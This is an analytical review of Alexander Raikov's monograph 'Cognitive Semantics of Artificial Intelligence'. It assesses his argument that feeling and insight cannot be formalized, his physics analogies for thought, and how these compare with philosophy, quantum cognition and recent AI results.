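# Alexander Raikov's "Cognitive Semantics of Artificial Intelligence": its claims, methods and reception

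## The book, its author and its readers

Alexander Raikov's *Cognitive Semantics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a short monograph about what the models inside artificial intelligence (AI) systems mean to the people who use them. Raikov, a Russian specialist in decision-support systems, holds that part of this meaning lies in feeling, intuition and unconscious thought, and that neither formal logic nor digital computation can represent that part. He proposes to reach it indirectly, through ideas from quantum physics, optics, relativity and chaos theory, and through his own method for bringing a group to a decision. He states his starting point in the abstract of a related paper: "Emotions, feelings, thoughts, insights, and transcendental state of mind cannot be formalised." Formalizing something here means stating it in explicit symbols and rules that a digital computer can process.

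The parts of this position are independent. A reader can accept that logic leaves out much of what people mean and still doubt that physics supplies what is missing. The decision method could speed up meetings even if the physics were wrong.

### Meaning in an AI system

Semantics concerns meaning. *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, a paper on how people learn words, divides knowledge of a language into its words, the rules for combining them and the meanings of the words, and puts the meanings first. A similar division applies to a computer model. Suppose a city government models its housing problem as a graph of factors, with an arrow of weight 0.4 from factor 7 to factor 12. The computer needs only the numbers. The people who built the model supply the semantics by specifying that factor 7 stands for rents and factor 12 for the families who leave the city each year. Raikov would also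 count as semantics an official's dread of the next rent rise, or a hunch that the families are leaving because of the schools rather than the rents. He calls the links to words, things and data "denotative semantics" and the part that exists in thought and feeling "cognitive semantics", a phrase that linguists use differently.

Symbolic AI is one of the two main ways of putting knowledge into a machine. Researchers write the knowledge out in a form that a person can read. A "frame" describes a kind of thing through slots to fill in, such as the date, place and attendees of a meeting. An "ontology" lists the categories in a domain and the relations that can hold between them. The program then draws conclusions by rules of inference. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* describes how this works in a robot. Everything the robot perceives must be turned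 into a formula in a formal language. Automated reasoning over these formulas selects an action, also expressed as a formula, which lower-level machinery turns into movement. An engineer can inspect every step, but the robot cannot reason about anything that has no formula. Raikov starts from this limitation in *Nonlogic Thought*, the book's third chapter, where he argues that frames and ontologies represent thinking at the "verbal-logical level", and that sudden insights and decisions without a cause show that formal logic is not enough.

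A neural network contains no such readable statements. Its simple units pass numbers to one another, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs fit the examples. A language model represents words and passages as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Each vector can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions, where related meanings tend to lie close together. *CID* (2026) extends this picture by treating a meaning as a state in that space and defining "cognitive work" as the change from one state to another. It also proposes a measure of how much a change matters, based on the shape of the space around it. The paper therefore treats meaning as something to calculate, which is close to the opposite of Raikov's starting point.

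Other researchers share Raikov's doubt that such systems understand anything. *Controlled Semantic Cognition*, a neuroscience paper on the anterior temporal lobe, a brain region that serves as a hub for concepts, grants that language models appear to store conceptual knowledge as vectors and to use it flexibly. But it denies that the models understand meanings, and describes them as repeating phrases that seem relevant. *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* only calls their understanding questionable. It points out that a teenager has learned nine or ten words a day since early childhood, often from a single example, while ChatGPT needed billions of examples.

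These doubts support Raikov less than they seem to. The neuroscientists compare the vectors in language models with those earlier researchers proposed for human semantic memory, and they use computer simulations to study how the brain handles concepts. They think people do something better than language models do, but not that it lies beyond computation. Their charge of mere repetition also looks too strong, and some of the evidence against it comes from Raikov's own later work. *Accelerating human–computer interaction through convergent conditions for LLM explanation*, a 2024 paper he co-wrote, reports an experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni in which an AI system that had learned how to learn matched or surpassed typical human answers at combining known concepts in new ways. *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift in AI research from the plain meanings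 of words towards metaphor, irony, humor and empathy.

Raikov's publisher, by contrast, writes in the book's description that the digital, logical and neural-network principles for representing knowledge "have not changed a lot" since the field began. This is defensible as a remark about the underlying mathematics, since vectors and logical formulas are both formal objects. It is less useful for judging what AI systems can do with meaning, and the book appeared before most of the progress that the 2026 paper describes.

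### Twenty-four chapters in 128 pages

Springer published Raikov's book as an e-book on 2 February 2021 and in softcover a day later, in SpringerBriefs in Applied Sciences and Technology, a series of short monographs. It has 128 pages after the front matter, with 24 chapters and 16 illustrations. Springer lists philosophy of mind among its topics, alongside AI and computational intelligence. The chapters average about five pages. The longest, on quantum semantics, has eight, and the last, on applications, has two. Chapters this short have room for an analogy and perhaps an equation, but very little for derivations or data.

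The chapter abstracts, which Springer and Raikov's former employer, the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, make freely available, show the order of the argument. The first five chapters deal with knowledge and the limits of formal description. In *History of Knowledge*, Raikov traces the formation of knowledge back to the birth of the Universe and infers that knowledge is much more complex than what AI researchers work with. The chapter has five references: a book about Neanderthals, Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, and web pages on the mythical bird Garuda, the "four pillars of knowledge" and sayings of Heraclitus. None of them is a work of cosmology or AI research, so the opening claim is best read as a speculative frame for the book. *Philosophy of Knowledge* covers philosophers from Aristotle to Husserl in four pages, and Raikov argues that most of them were interested in a side of knowledge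 that no one can formalize.

The fourth chapter, *Hidden Consciousness*, introduces the two kinds of semantics, along with psychological complexes that interfere with rational thought. In *Formalized Semantics*, Raikov concedes that thinking produces discrete, formal objects and that these make up the denotative semantics of AI models, but he maintains that thinking itself resists full formalization.

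In chapter six, *Cosmomicrophysical Thinking*, Raikov turns to physics. He argues that because neurons consist of atoms, thinking depends on cosmic and quantum fields. Digital computers also consist of atoms, so this premise alone does not distinguish minds from machines.

Before he develops the physics, Raikov spends three chapters on people and their goals. *Nonlocal Brainstorming* concerns group decisions over a network, where he considers cognitive semantics most clearly useful. Its abstract also makes one of the book's strangest proposals, that AI could improve such sessions by taking into account the electrical behavior of a "gas-discharge plasma" in the participants' body cells. *Purposeful Creativity* treats the setting of goals as an inverse problem, in which the solver works back from a desired result to the actions that would produce it. It cites David Perkins's book on breakthrough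 thinking, a 1969 paper by V. K. Ivanov on "incorrect" (that is, ill-posed) problems in topological spaces, and John Kelley's textbook of topology. The mathematics is well established, but applying it to human goals, which Raikov himself says nobody can describe completely in formal terms, needs defending. *Cognitive Structures* lists what an AI architecture would need in order to model the human mind, including free will and self-awareness as well as more ordinary items such as real-time operation and a large knowledge base.

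From page 51 to page 115, about half the book, Raikov draws on physics and related mathematics. He starts with *Quantum Semantics* and *Optical Semantics*, then treats thoughts as events that relativity and chaos theory might describe, and returns to waves and quanta near the end. The twenty-second chapter, *Thought Interferometry*, stands out because it proposes a test. Raikov suggests that if consciousness has the nature of a physical field, it should respond to outside signals, and an interferometer, an instrument that compares overlapping waves, could detect the interference. He calls his quantum-wave model "hypothetical" in this chapter, but readers could easily miss that caution because the chapter titles sound confident.

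The penultimate chapter combines the two kinds of semantics in a single architecture. In *Applications* (pages 121 and 122), Raikov then states that the approach has already been confirmed in practice, in decision-support systems, development strategies for industries, the cleaning of large data sets and the assessment of manufacturers' strategic risks. He covers all these uses in two pages, which leaves little room for evidence.

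### Raikov's career and his view of AI risk

Most of what is known about Raikov's career comes from the author note that booksellers print with the book. From 1992 to 1999 he headed the analytical technology department of the Russian president's administration. When the book came out, he was a leading researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Control Sciences, a professor at MIREA – Russian Technological University, and head of the AI department at Moscow State University's National Center for Digital Economy. He holds a Russian doctorate in technical sciences and a government prize for science and technology, and according to the note he has published 7 books and 450 papers. His 2024 paper on language models lists the Jinan Institute of Supercomputing Technology, in Shandong, China, as its first affiliation. The Institute of Control Sciences' catalogue now marks his staff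 entry as out of date, which is consistent with a move but doesn't show when it happened.

This background helps to explain a book that might otherwise look like pure speculation. Raikov's usual example of intelligence at work is a group of senior people who must agree on a strategy. He used this example again a year after the book, in an article with Massimiliano Pirani, an information engineer at Marche Polytechnic University in Italy. *Human-Machine Duality* (Raikov and Pirani, 2022) describes discussions among heads of government bodies and company managers who often do not say plainly what they think or feel, and who have their own interests to promote. Such meetings are hard to model on a computer. That difficulty is a good reason to think that the model leaves something out, but not yet a reason to think that the missing part is quantum-mechanical.

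In the same article, Raikov and Pirani write that the main ethical harm of AI will come from people's trust in its results, not from an uncontrollable superintelligence or "killer drones". They expect errors in data to pass into decisions, people's own analytical abilities to decay, and users to misunderstand what a system's output means. They also argue that companies under market pressure sometimes neglect their codes of ethics, and that the fear of a damaged reputation restrains them. AI tools for manipulating public opinion weaken that restraint, so Raikov and Pirani look to citizens to organize themselves, through what they call network democracy, and form a consistent opinion of their own.

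The emphasis on trust fits the book's thesis. If an important part of a model's meaning exists only in people, then someone who accepts the output without interpreting it loses that part. But Raikov and Pirani give little support for ranking superintelligence as the lesser danger. They cite a reference and do not compare how likely or how severe the different harms are. A few pages later they write that nobody knows how strong AI, by which they mean a system with authentic understanding of what it does, will affect human life, and that people might one day be unable to keep up with it. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with their confident ranking. The two dangers can also occur together, since people who trust a very capable system too readily would be slow to notice that they had lost control of it. The article dates from 2022 and uses GPT-3 as its example of an impressive language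 model.

### Reviews and citations

As of December 2026, a few searches in English and Russian had found no independent review of the book, no dated count of its citations, and no work by an unconnected author that mentions or tests its claims. The searches were not exhaustive and could easily have missed a notice in a Russian journal that search engines index badly.

The notices that turned up come from institutions and repeat the publisher's text. The Institute of the Information Society, where Raikov sits on the supervisory board, posted *Springer publishes a book by Alexander Raikov* in March 2021. Its credited source is the Moscow State University center where he ran the AI department. HSE University in Moscow also has a catalogue record for *Cognitive Semantics of Artificial Intelligence*, with the publisher's description and keywords ranging from knowledge management to laser optics.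 Neither the notice nor the record contains an assessment of the book's argument.

Raikov has used the book's ideas in later work. The 2022 article with Pirani takes up the distinction between denotative and cognitive semantics, and the 2024 paper on language models twice cites "Raikov, 2021a", which is probably the book. The first citation supports the statement that AI is developing towards a cognitive level that cannot be formalized and that involves quantum and optical effects. The second supports the statement that GPT-type models cannot take cognitive semantics into account, because they generate text step by step from what came before and because their inference follows classical cause and effect. In both places, the paper relies on the earlier work as an authority without testing it. A source from 2021 offers limited support for the second statement, since GPT-4, the model named in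 the paper's introduction, came out two years later.

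## Two kinds of meaning and the case against digital AI

Raikov distinguishes a model's denotative semantics, its links to things and data, from its cognitive semantics, what it means in people's thoughts and feelings. Whether a language model really cannot take cognitive semantics into account depends on where he draws the line between the two. Suppose a city government models its ten-year plan, with an arrow from the factor "public trust" to "compliance with new parking rules". Analysts can link "public trust" to the share of residents who tell a pollster that they trust the council, turnout at local elections, and the wording of posts about the mayor. They can also attach evidence to the arrow, such as figures from districts where trust fell and parking fines rose. All of this is denotative, because every item is a sign that a computer can store. In an emergency nobody has time to collect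 such data, so *Accelerating Decision-Making in Transport Emergency with Artificial Intelligence* (Raikov, 2020) proposes using a neural network trained on past documents instead, which makes the network part of the denotative semantics.

On his account, the data don't capture what trust means to the people in the room. One council member may remember a school the city promised to keep and then demolished, and may feel uneasy whenever a colleague says residents will go along with the plan. That unease affects which factors she proposes and how much weight she gives them. Raikov and Pirani concede that data capture "numerical traces" of such states, but deny that signs can record them fully.

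In a table in the 2020 paper, Raikov matches the two kinds of semantics to psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). He assigns cognitive semantics to System 1, which he calls non-logical, unconscious, associative and "uncaused", and credits with creativity and sudden insight. He assigns denotative semantics to System 2, the source of logical inference, and "partially" places deep learning there too. The word "uncaused" does not come from the psychologists. They study intuition by changing what people see first and measuring how their quick judgments shift, a method that assumes these judgments have causes. Raikov is more careful in the text around the table, where he allows that an intuitive decision can be partly conscious and an analytical one partly unconscious.

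By the book's penultimate chapter, Raikov has widened the term "cognitive semantics" to include non-local, subatomic and relativistic effects. He holds that neither logic nor even deep neural networks can fully capture these effects. The term now covers things as different as a council member's unease and the state of a particle. This wider usage assumes that feelings depend on such effects in a way that matters to their meaning, and the chapters on physics would have to show that they do.

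Linguists will associate the phrase "cognitive semantics" with George Lakoff, who argues that people's concepts depend on their senses and on their physical and social experience. For instance, he traces the metaphor of prices "rising" to the sight of a pile getting higher as someone adds to it. Kuznetsov (2012), who worked at the same institute as Raikov, had already discussed Lakoff's theory in relation to AI in *Cognitive semantics and artificial intelligence*. Kuznetsov (2014), in *On conceptual semantics*, found a similar emphasis on human physical nature in the work of Steven Pinker, who holds that the brain represents word meanings in a language of thought that comes before speech. Lakoff and Pinker both try to describe the hidden structure of meaning, whereas Raikov reserves the term for whatever such a description leaves out. Evidence for Lakoff's theory therefore doesn't support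 Raikov's, and may count against it, because each successful description leaves less out.

### Weak and strong AI

The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in 1980, the first for the view that programs are useful tools for studying the mind and the second for the view that the right program would itself be a mind. Raikov uses the terms for two kinds of system. In *Слабый vs Сильный искусственный интеллект* ("Weak vs Strong Artificial Intelligence"), Raikov (2020) calls traditional AI weak and describes strong AI as "a kind of opposite" to it, not a later stage of its development. Strong AI in this sense operates in an informal, non-causal space and needs people as a direct part of the process. He also puts its "continual power" tens of orders of magnitude above that of ordinary AI. Such a comparison needs a unit, so it is an odd claim to make about something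 that resists formal description.

Raikov equates strong AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in both of his 2020 papers. Two years later, Raikov and Pirani say it is wrong to treat the terms as synonyms. They define AGI by its performance, as a system that handles different kinds of tasks at an acceptable level, and strong AI by its authentic understanding of what it does.

The later definitions are better because they allow for a digital system that does many things well without understanding any of them. That possibility is coherent, whether or not it describes today's language models. The 2020 emergency paper rules it out by calling AGI "fundamentally non-formalizable", so a digital computer could never count as AGI, however well it performed. Stated this way, the claim concerns Raikov's definition of AGI rather than computers.

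### The argument and its premises

Raikov's case against digital AI can be laid out like this:

1. Feelings, insight and free will cannot be fully formalized.
2. Digital systems, neural networks included, hold only formalized content.
3. Sound collective decisions depend on the part that nobody can formalize.

AI therefore needs another kind of semantics, which it can reach only by indirect means.

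Raikov relies on examples for the claim about feelings and insight, chiefly the uncaused decisions and sudden insights in the book's third chapter. In the emergency paper he adds an observation about introspection, that an emotion "disappears or loses its nature and creative power" as soon as someone tries to describe it. This is partly right, since people who put their anger into words sometimes find that it fades. But it fades because they are describing their own anger, and a colleague who notices the raised voice can describe the anger without making it fade.

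None of these examples shows that formalization is impossible rather than unfinished. By contrast, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. He defined computation exactly and derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. A similar proof about feelings would need an exact definition of feeling, which Raikov says nobody can give.

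His own papers also soften the claim. *The architecture of non-local semantics for artificial general intelligence* (2022) deals with "weak formalisable" aspects of consciousness alongside non-formalizable ones, which suggests that formalizability is a matter of degree. Raikov and Pirani go further and state that cognitive semantics corresponds to a mathematical category for which certain axioms hold. Perhaps they mean that mathematics can describe the overall shape of a space of meanings but not its contents. Even on that reading, part of cognitive semantics is formalizable.

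A separate weakness in the appeal to uncaused decisions is that, even if some human decisions had no cause, it would not follow that they were beyond formal description. On the usual reading of quantum theory, nothing causes a radioactive atom to decay at one moment rather than another. Physicists still describe the decay of a large sample with an exact law, N(t) = N₀e^(−λt), where N₀ is the initial number of atoms and λ the rate of decay, and a digital computer can simulate the process with random numbers.

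Raikov's case is stronger when it concerns what feelings are like. Philosophers such as Thomas Nagel and Frank Jackson have argued that a complete account of the nerve signals involved in dread would leave out what dread is like for the person who feels it. Other philosophers dispute this, but it is a serious position. But Raikov's argument needs a claim about what feelings do in thinking and deciding. Raikov and Pirani themselves mention that David Chalmers, who named the "hard problem" of consciousness, puts the construction of meanings among the "easy problems", his term for those that an account of mechanisms could in principle solve.

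Raikov bases his premise about digital systems on a remark in the emergency paper that neural networks "can be represented by logic also". This is correct as a statement about mechanism, since a network on a digital computer is a finite set of numbers and arithmetic operations, all carried out by logic gates. Raikov infers that the meaning of such a system is purely denotative, but that does not follow. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the firing of a nerve cell in 1952, and nobody concluded that people can mean only what the equations express. Raikov might answer that those equations leave out quantum effects, but quantum theory is a formal theory too. If a formal description of a brain's workings does not settle what its states mean, neither does a formal description of a neural network. The claim that discrete computers have a defect that optical ones would avoid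 is a separate one, which belongs with his physics.

Nor does a machine need an explicit theory of a feeling in order to pick up some of its meaning. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood had people rate things on scales such as good–bad and heavy–light, and found that three dimensions accounted for most of the variation: evaluation (pleasant or unpleasant), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Surov (2022), in *Opening the Black Box*, looked for these dimensions in word2vec, a language model trained to predict missing words in about 100 billion words of news text. The model represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. To find the evaluation axis, Surov averaged the vectors of five favorable words (good, light, well, fine, yes) and subtracted the average for five unfavorable ones (bad, dark, poor, vice, no):

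Z = W(good) − W(bad)

The score of any other word w is the scalar product w · Z. The city's analysts could score the words in posts about the mayor this way without writing any rules about emotions.

For potency and activity, Surov used six groups of words for the stages of a process, from perception to the evaluation of results, and assigned them positions 60 degrees apart on a circle. The groups landed within six degrees of those positions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method builds its axes from the same six groups, and any six mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length would land exactly on the predicted positions. Earlier work that Surov cites provides better evidence. In one study, evaluation correlated with 208 of word2vec's 300 raw dimensions, potency with 187 and activity with 175. Other researchers built maps of five languages from synonyms and antonyms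 alone, and Osgood's dimensions were the main components each time.

Raikov could reply that these are the numerical traces he has already conceded, and that the vector for "grief" involves no feeling of grief. He would be right, but a planner who wants to know how residents regard a new tower block is looking for such traces. Raikov needs to show which decision would go wrong without the rest of the meaning.

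Raikov's own table causes a difficulty for the premise about collective decisions. It lists the "necessary conditions for purposeful and sustainable decision-making" under System 2, the denotative side, and according to the accompanying text, intuition may need information from deliberate thinking to avoid mistakes. Feelings do matter in a meeting, and a plan that ignores the council member's unease may fail when she votes against it. Somebody therefore has to take her unease into account, and she can do that herself. Raikov and Pirani seem to agree, since they write that people should build the cognitive semantics in a hybrid system of humans and machines. The need to account for feelings is a sensible reason to keep people in the meeting, but it does little to justify giving the computer a new kind of semantics.

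### Searle, Dreyfus and Harnad

Philosophers made related arguments long before Raikov. In Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions by following a rule book. Chinese speakers outside find his answers perfect, yet he understands nothing. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols by their shapes is not enough for meaning. Critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, book and paper. Searle answers that the man could memorize the book and still not understand.

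Raikov reaches a conclusion similar to Searle's, but his argument is riskier. Searle assumes that the Chinese room performs perfectly, so no achievement by a machine could count against him. Raikov expects digital AI to fall short at insight and good group decisions, and evidence could show that he is wrong.

Hubert Dreyfus, author of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), comes closer to the council member's hunch. He argued that human skill depends on having a body and on background know-how that nobody has written down as rules. Raikov and Pirani summarize a similar argument that computers can never acquire natural intelligence because human knowledge is partly tacit. This was a strong objection to programs that relied on hand-written rules, but it is weaker against networks that learn from examples. Such networks can recognize faces, which people do without being able to explain how, so knowledge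 being tacit does not by itself prevent a digital machine from acquiring it.

In 1990, Stevan Harnad illustrated the symbol grounding problem with a learner who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and so can only pass from one meaningless symbol to the next. His remedy was to connect the basic symbols to categories that a system learns through its senses. Harnad's problem falls within what Raikov calls denotative semantics. Attaching poll results to "public trust" connects signs to other signs, and the system still needs a way to link them to actual residents. Engineers can work on this problem with cameras and robots, but Raikov doubts that this would be enough, because he thinks a computer without people's tacit knowledge may misjudge what its sensors record.

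### Do language models understand?

Language models have revived the dispute. In *Cognitive Analysis of Logical-Semantic Structures in LLMs*, Nabidullin, Ordabayev and Tulegenova take a position near Raikov's, arguing that a model processes meaning merely as a distribution of tokens, the words and word fragments it reads and writes. This fairly describes what the training rewards, but it does not settle what a model builds internally to predict tokens well. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the computations in one of its Claude models as it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The model used its representation of the state to reach the answer, much as a person would use the concept in reasoning.

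Baryshnikov (2025), in *Semantics of Intensional Contexts and Generative AI*, identifies a narrower difficulty. "The mayor believes that residents trust the council" can be true even if the residents do not, so a reader has to track the mayor's beliefs separately from the facts. Baryshnikov considers beliefs, desires and knowledge a particular challenge for current models. This difficulty does come from mental states, as Raikov would expect. But logicians have long formalized such sentences using the possible worlds that fit what a person believes, so the difficulty does not show that the meaning is non-formalizable.

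Others separate understanding from consciousness. Mikhailov (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Think?*, argues that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) credits language models with a genuine semantic intelligence that involves no felt experience. It also draws on quantum cognition, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory to model human judgment, and argues that the same quantum-like structures describe meaning in people and in language models. If that is right, ordinary digital computers already produce the kind of pattern that Raikov thinks they cannot. The paper says that its conclusion requires "a revision of inherited concepts of understanding". A reader who thinks that understanding requires felt experience can reject that revision, and no experiment on a language model's answers will prove that reader wrong.

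### Insight and the mathematics of 2026

Insight is easier to test than feeling because it produces results. Raikov and Pirani describe it as a long search, then a stretch with little progress, an event that supplies a cue, a sudden "cognitive snap", and finally the working out of details. Raikov's 2020 table lists insight under cognitive semantics, so a system with only denotative semantics should be poor at problems that experts have failed to solve for decades.

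On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published a proof of one such problem, the local smoothing conjecture, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is roughly that waves can focus extremely strongly only for a very short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is far milder than in the worst case. According to 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the key to the AI's proof, which covers every dimension, is a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and, a day later, a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

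Raikov concedes that thinking produces formal objects, but that concession does not cover this case, because the process that found the auxiliary equation also ran on digital computers.

A defender of Raikov could say that the machines reached their results by brute search. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives this some support. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also questioned whether the company had followed a direction it learned about from his work with Levent Alpöge. If it had, part of the insight was human.

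Other results do not fit this explanation well. In *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, OpenAI reports that a general-purpose model settled a question of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or set it up to search through proof strategies. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes "clever new ideas" in 372 papers that OpenAI released in October. A long search also does not show that insight is missing, because the sequence that Raikov and Pirani describe begins with a long search.

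The same results also partly support Raikov. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* examines an AI proof in quantum information theory and finds its central idea, a way of aligning a set of quantum states, deep in the paper and without any emphasis. Yuen writes that the Lean version "doesn't give me any understanding". Brumfiel's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports similar comments from mathematicians about Navier–Stokes. OpenAI calls its October manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them. A text can thus be formally complete and still mean very little to its readers, which is close to Raikov's starting point. But mathematicians have been able to put the missing meaning into words, though it was hard to find. They are explaining the proofs to one another, and those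 who checked the Erdős result wrote a companion paper that sets out the argument and its background.

The proofs would read the same whether or not anything in the machine felt like a cognitive snap, so we cannot tell from them whether it did. Raikov can still hold that digital AI has no felt meaning, but he can no longer use insight as evidence that AI needs such meaning.

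## Physics as a model of thought

Raikov uses physics in three ways. He draws analogies from it, as when he compares a sudden insight to the jump of a quantum particle. He applies its mathematics to ordinary data. He also makes literal claims about the brain, for instance that thinking may involve entanglement with distant matter. An analogy only has to be illuminating, but a calculation should give better results than simpler ones, and a claim about the brain has to agree with measurements.

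| Idea from physics | What Raikov applies it to | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition, wave and particle | Meaning that depends on context | Analogy |
| Quantum jumps and collapse | Sudden insight | Analogy |
| Hadamard operator | Word counts in documents | Mathematical tool |
| Minkowski space, Lorentz boosts | Steering and speeding up thought | Proposed tool |
| Optical computing | Giving AI cognitive semantics | Proposed tool |
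| Entanglement | "Non-local" mind | Analogy and literal claim |
| Waves and fields | Consciousness | Analogy and literal claim |
| Gas-discharge plasma | Electronic brainstorming | Literal claim |

### Context, insight and quantum probability

A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of several states, until a measurement yields one of them, a change physicists call collapse. In *Accelerating Decision-Making in Transport Emergency with Artificial Intelligence*, Raikov compares the particle's dual nature as particle and wave to a word whose meaning depends on context. For example, "trust" can mean confidence in someone or a legal arrangement for holding property, and in "housing trust" it has the legal sense.

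Other researchers had already given this comparison a mathematical form. In 2003 Aerts and Czachor, in *Quantum Aspects of Semantic Analysis and Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, restated the analysis of word meanings in Hilbert space, the kind of vector space that quantum theory uses, and found formal structures also found in quantum mechanics. *Quantum Logic of Semantic Space* presents a 2006 model in which a word such as "Reagan" begins as a mixture of senses and a context word such as "Iran" collapses it onto one of them. The model uses vectors and doesn't require any quantum object, and its creators call the phrase "quantum logic" in their title "promissory".

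The analogy with insight is weaker. A measurement gives one outcome from a set that the physicist can list beforehand, with probabilities fixed by the theory, whereas people who have an insight often find an option that nobody had listed. Raikov also likens the loss of interference when someone detects which path a particle took to the impossibility of describing feelings logically. But physicists describe this loss exactly. If V measures how visible the interference is and D how well the paths can be told apart, then V² + D² cannot exceed 1.

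Quantum cognition, which does not assume a quantum brain, has made better use of this mathematics. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50 percent of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when the question about Clinton came first, and 57 percent did when it followed the same question about Al Gore. In the quantum model, answering one question changes the state that the next question acts on, so the order matters. Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer derived a precise prediction from this. The share of people who answer yes to one question and no to the other should be the same in both orders:

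p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes)

In 2014 they and their colleagues reported that 70 national surveys fitted the equation well. David Kellen and colleagues later showed that models using classical probability can also satisfy it. The result therefore supports the quantum formula as a description of answers but does not show that a quantum formula is necessary.

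*Matrix-qubit algorithm for semantic analysis of probabilistic data* (Surov, 2024) brings this approach close to Raikov's subject. It represents the "subjective meaning" of a context as the state of a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, and recovers that state from observed probabilities by decomposing a matrix of complex numbers. This quantum semantics is explicit and computable. Digital machines also produce the relevant statistics. In 2026, the answers of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to questions about combined concepts violated Bell's inequalities, which limit how strongly answers can correlate if each is fixed in advance and independent of the other question. A violation is surprising with distant particles because no ordinary influence could travel between them in time, but a single language model answers both parts of a question, so one part can affect the other.

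### The Hadamard operator on word counts

Raikov does describe one definite procedure. In *Accelerating Decision-Making in Transport Emergency with Artificial Intelligence* he applies the Hadamard operator, a basic step in quantum computing, to histograms of how often words occur in documents, and he emulates it on a common computer. In its standard form, the operator turns two numbers into their sum and their difference, each divided by the square root of 2:

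H(a, b) = ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

Suppose a city report contains "rent" three times and "school" once. The counts (3, 1) become (4/√2, 2/√2), or about (2.83, 1.41). Applying the step again returns (3, 1), so it neither adds nor loses information.

Raikov says the operator makes the coverage of a set of documents "more complete". He may be thinking of word counts like (3, 0), which become about (2.12, 2.12), so that a word missing from the report receives some weight. But the operator would give the same weight to an unrelated word, such as "giraffe", in the second position. It also turns (1, 3) into about (2.83, −1.41), and a negative count has no obvious meaning.

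The operator also does not change how similar two documents are. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the operator preserves all lengths and angles. For (3, 1) and (1, 3), the cosine is 6/10 both before and after the transformation. Raikov adds that the operator keeps the mapping between documents and words mathematically closed, as his method for group decisions requires, but the untransformed counts would also satisfy this condition.

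On a quantum computer, applying the operator to each of n qubits in their starting state creates a superposition of all 2ⁿ bit strings, and an algorithm can then make wrong answers cancel. Word counts on an ordinary computer gain nothing from this. The transformation could still help if a later step, such as discarding small values, made good use of the new numbers. Running the same search with and without the operator could test this, but Raikov's account of the operator includes no such comparison.

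Raikov's *Convergent synthesis of cognitive model based on deep learning and quantum semantics* proposes emulating non-formalizable meaning with heuristic algorithms inspired by quantum mechanics. Algorithms are formal procedures, so if this worked, a digital computer could capture at least the useful part of that meaning.

### Entangled thoughts and Lorentz boosts

In *Entanglement of Thought*, Raikov (2021) suggests that collapse and entanglement could bring "non-local aspects of mind" into the semantics of AI models. Entangled particles have a joint state that separate descriptions of each particle cannot fully capture. For example, two electrons can have a total spin of zero. If physicists measure both spins along the same direction, one always turns out "up" and the other "down", however far apart the electrons are.

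Raikov had used this example three years earlier in a Russian paper on building cognitive models automatically, *Автоматизированный синтез когнитивной модели на основе анализа больших данных и глубокого обучения*. In it, he matches the mental meaning of a model to a composite quantum system with total spin zero. A departure from zero would indicate that a group's discussion could become either less or more stable, so the comparison makes no prediction yet.

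Entanglement cannot carry a message. If two council members in different cities each measured one electron of an entangled pair, each would see "up" half the time, whatever the other did. They would discover the correlation only by comparing their results over the telephone. In certain coordination games, two players who may not communicate can win about 85 percent of rounds with entangled particles, but at most 75 percent without them. However, they need well-protected particles and instruments to measure them. When colleagues arrive at the same hunch, shared experience is a more likely explanation.

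In the chapter on quantum semantics, Raikov writes of describing the behavior of objects by completely duplicating them as "atomic twins". The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out any device that copies an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Physicists can prepare many copies of a state they already know, but nobody knows the full quantum state of a stone, let alone a brain.

Raikov (2021), in *Thought Boosts*, turns to relativity. He represents thoughts as events in Minkowski space, which combines the three dimensions of space with time, and suggests that Lorentz boosts could transform them "purposefully and stably" and so help to accelerate thinking. In physics, a boost converts one observer's coordinates into those of another who moves at a constant speed v:

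t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here t is the time of an event, x is its position along the direction of motion and c is the speed of light. If someone makes two remarks eight minutes apart from the same chair, an observer passing at 60 percent of the speed of light measures ten minutes between them, because γ is 1.25. A clock in the room still measures eight minutes, and the speaker's speed of thought does not change.

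A more promising reading is that a boost represents a change of viewpoint. Observers in relativity disagree about times and distances but agree on the interval, a particular combination of the two. Participants in a meeting might likewise disagree about a plan but still have something underlying in common. To use this analogy in a calculation, Raikov would need a rule for the distance between two thoughts and an equivalent of the speed of light.

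### Optical semantics and the photonic computer

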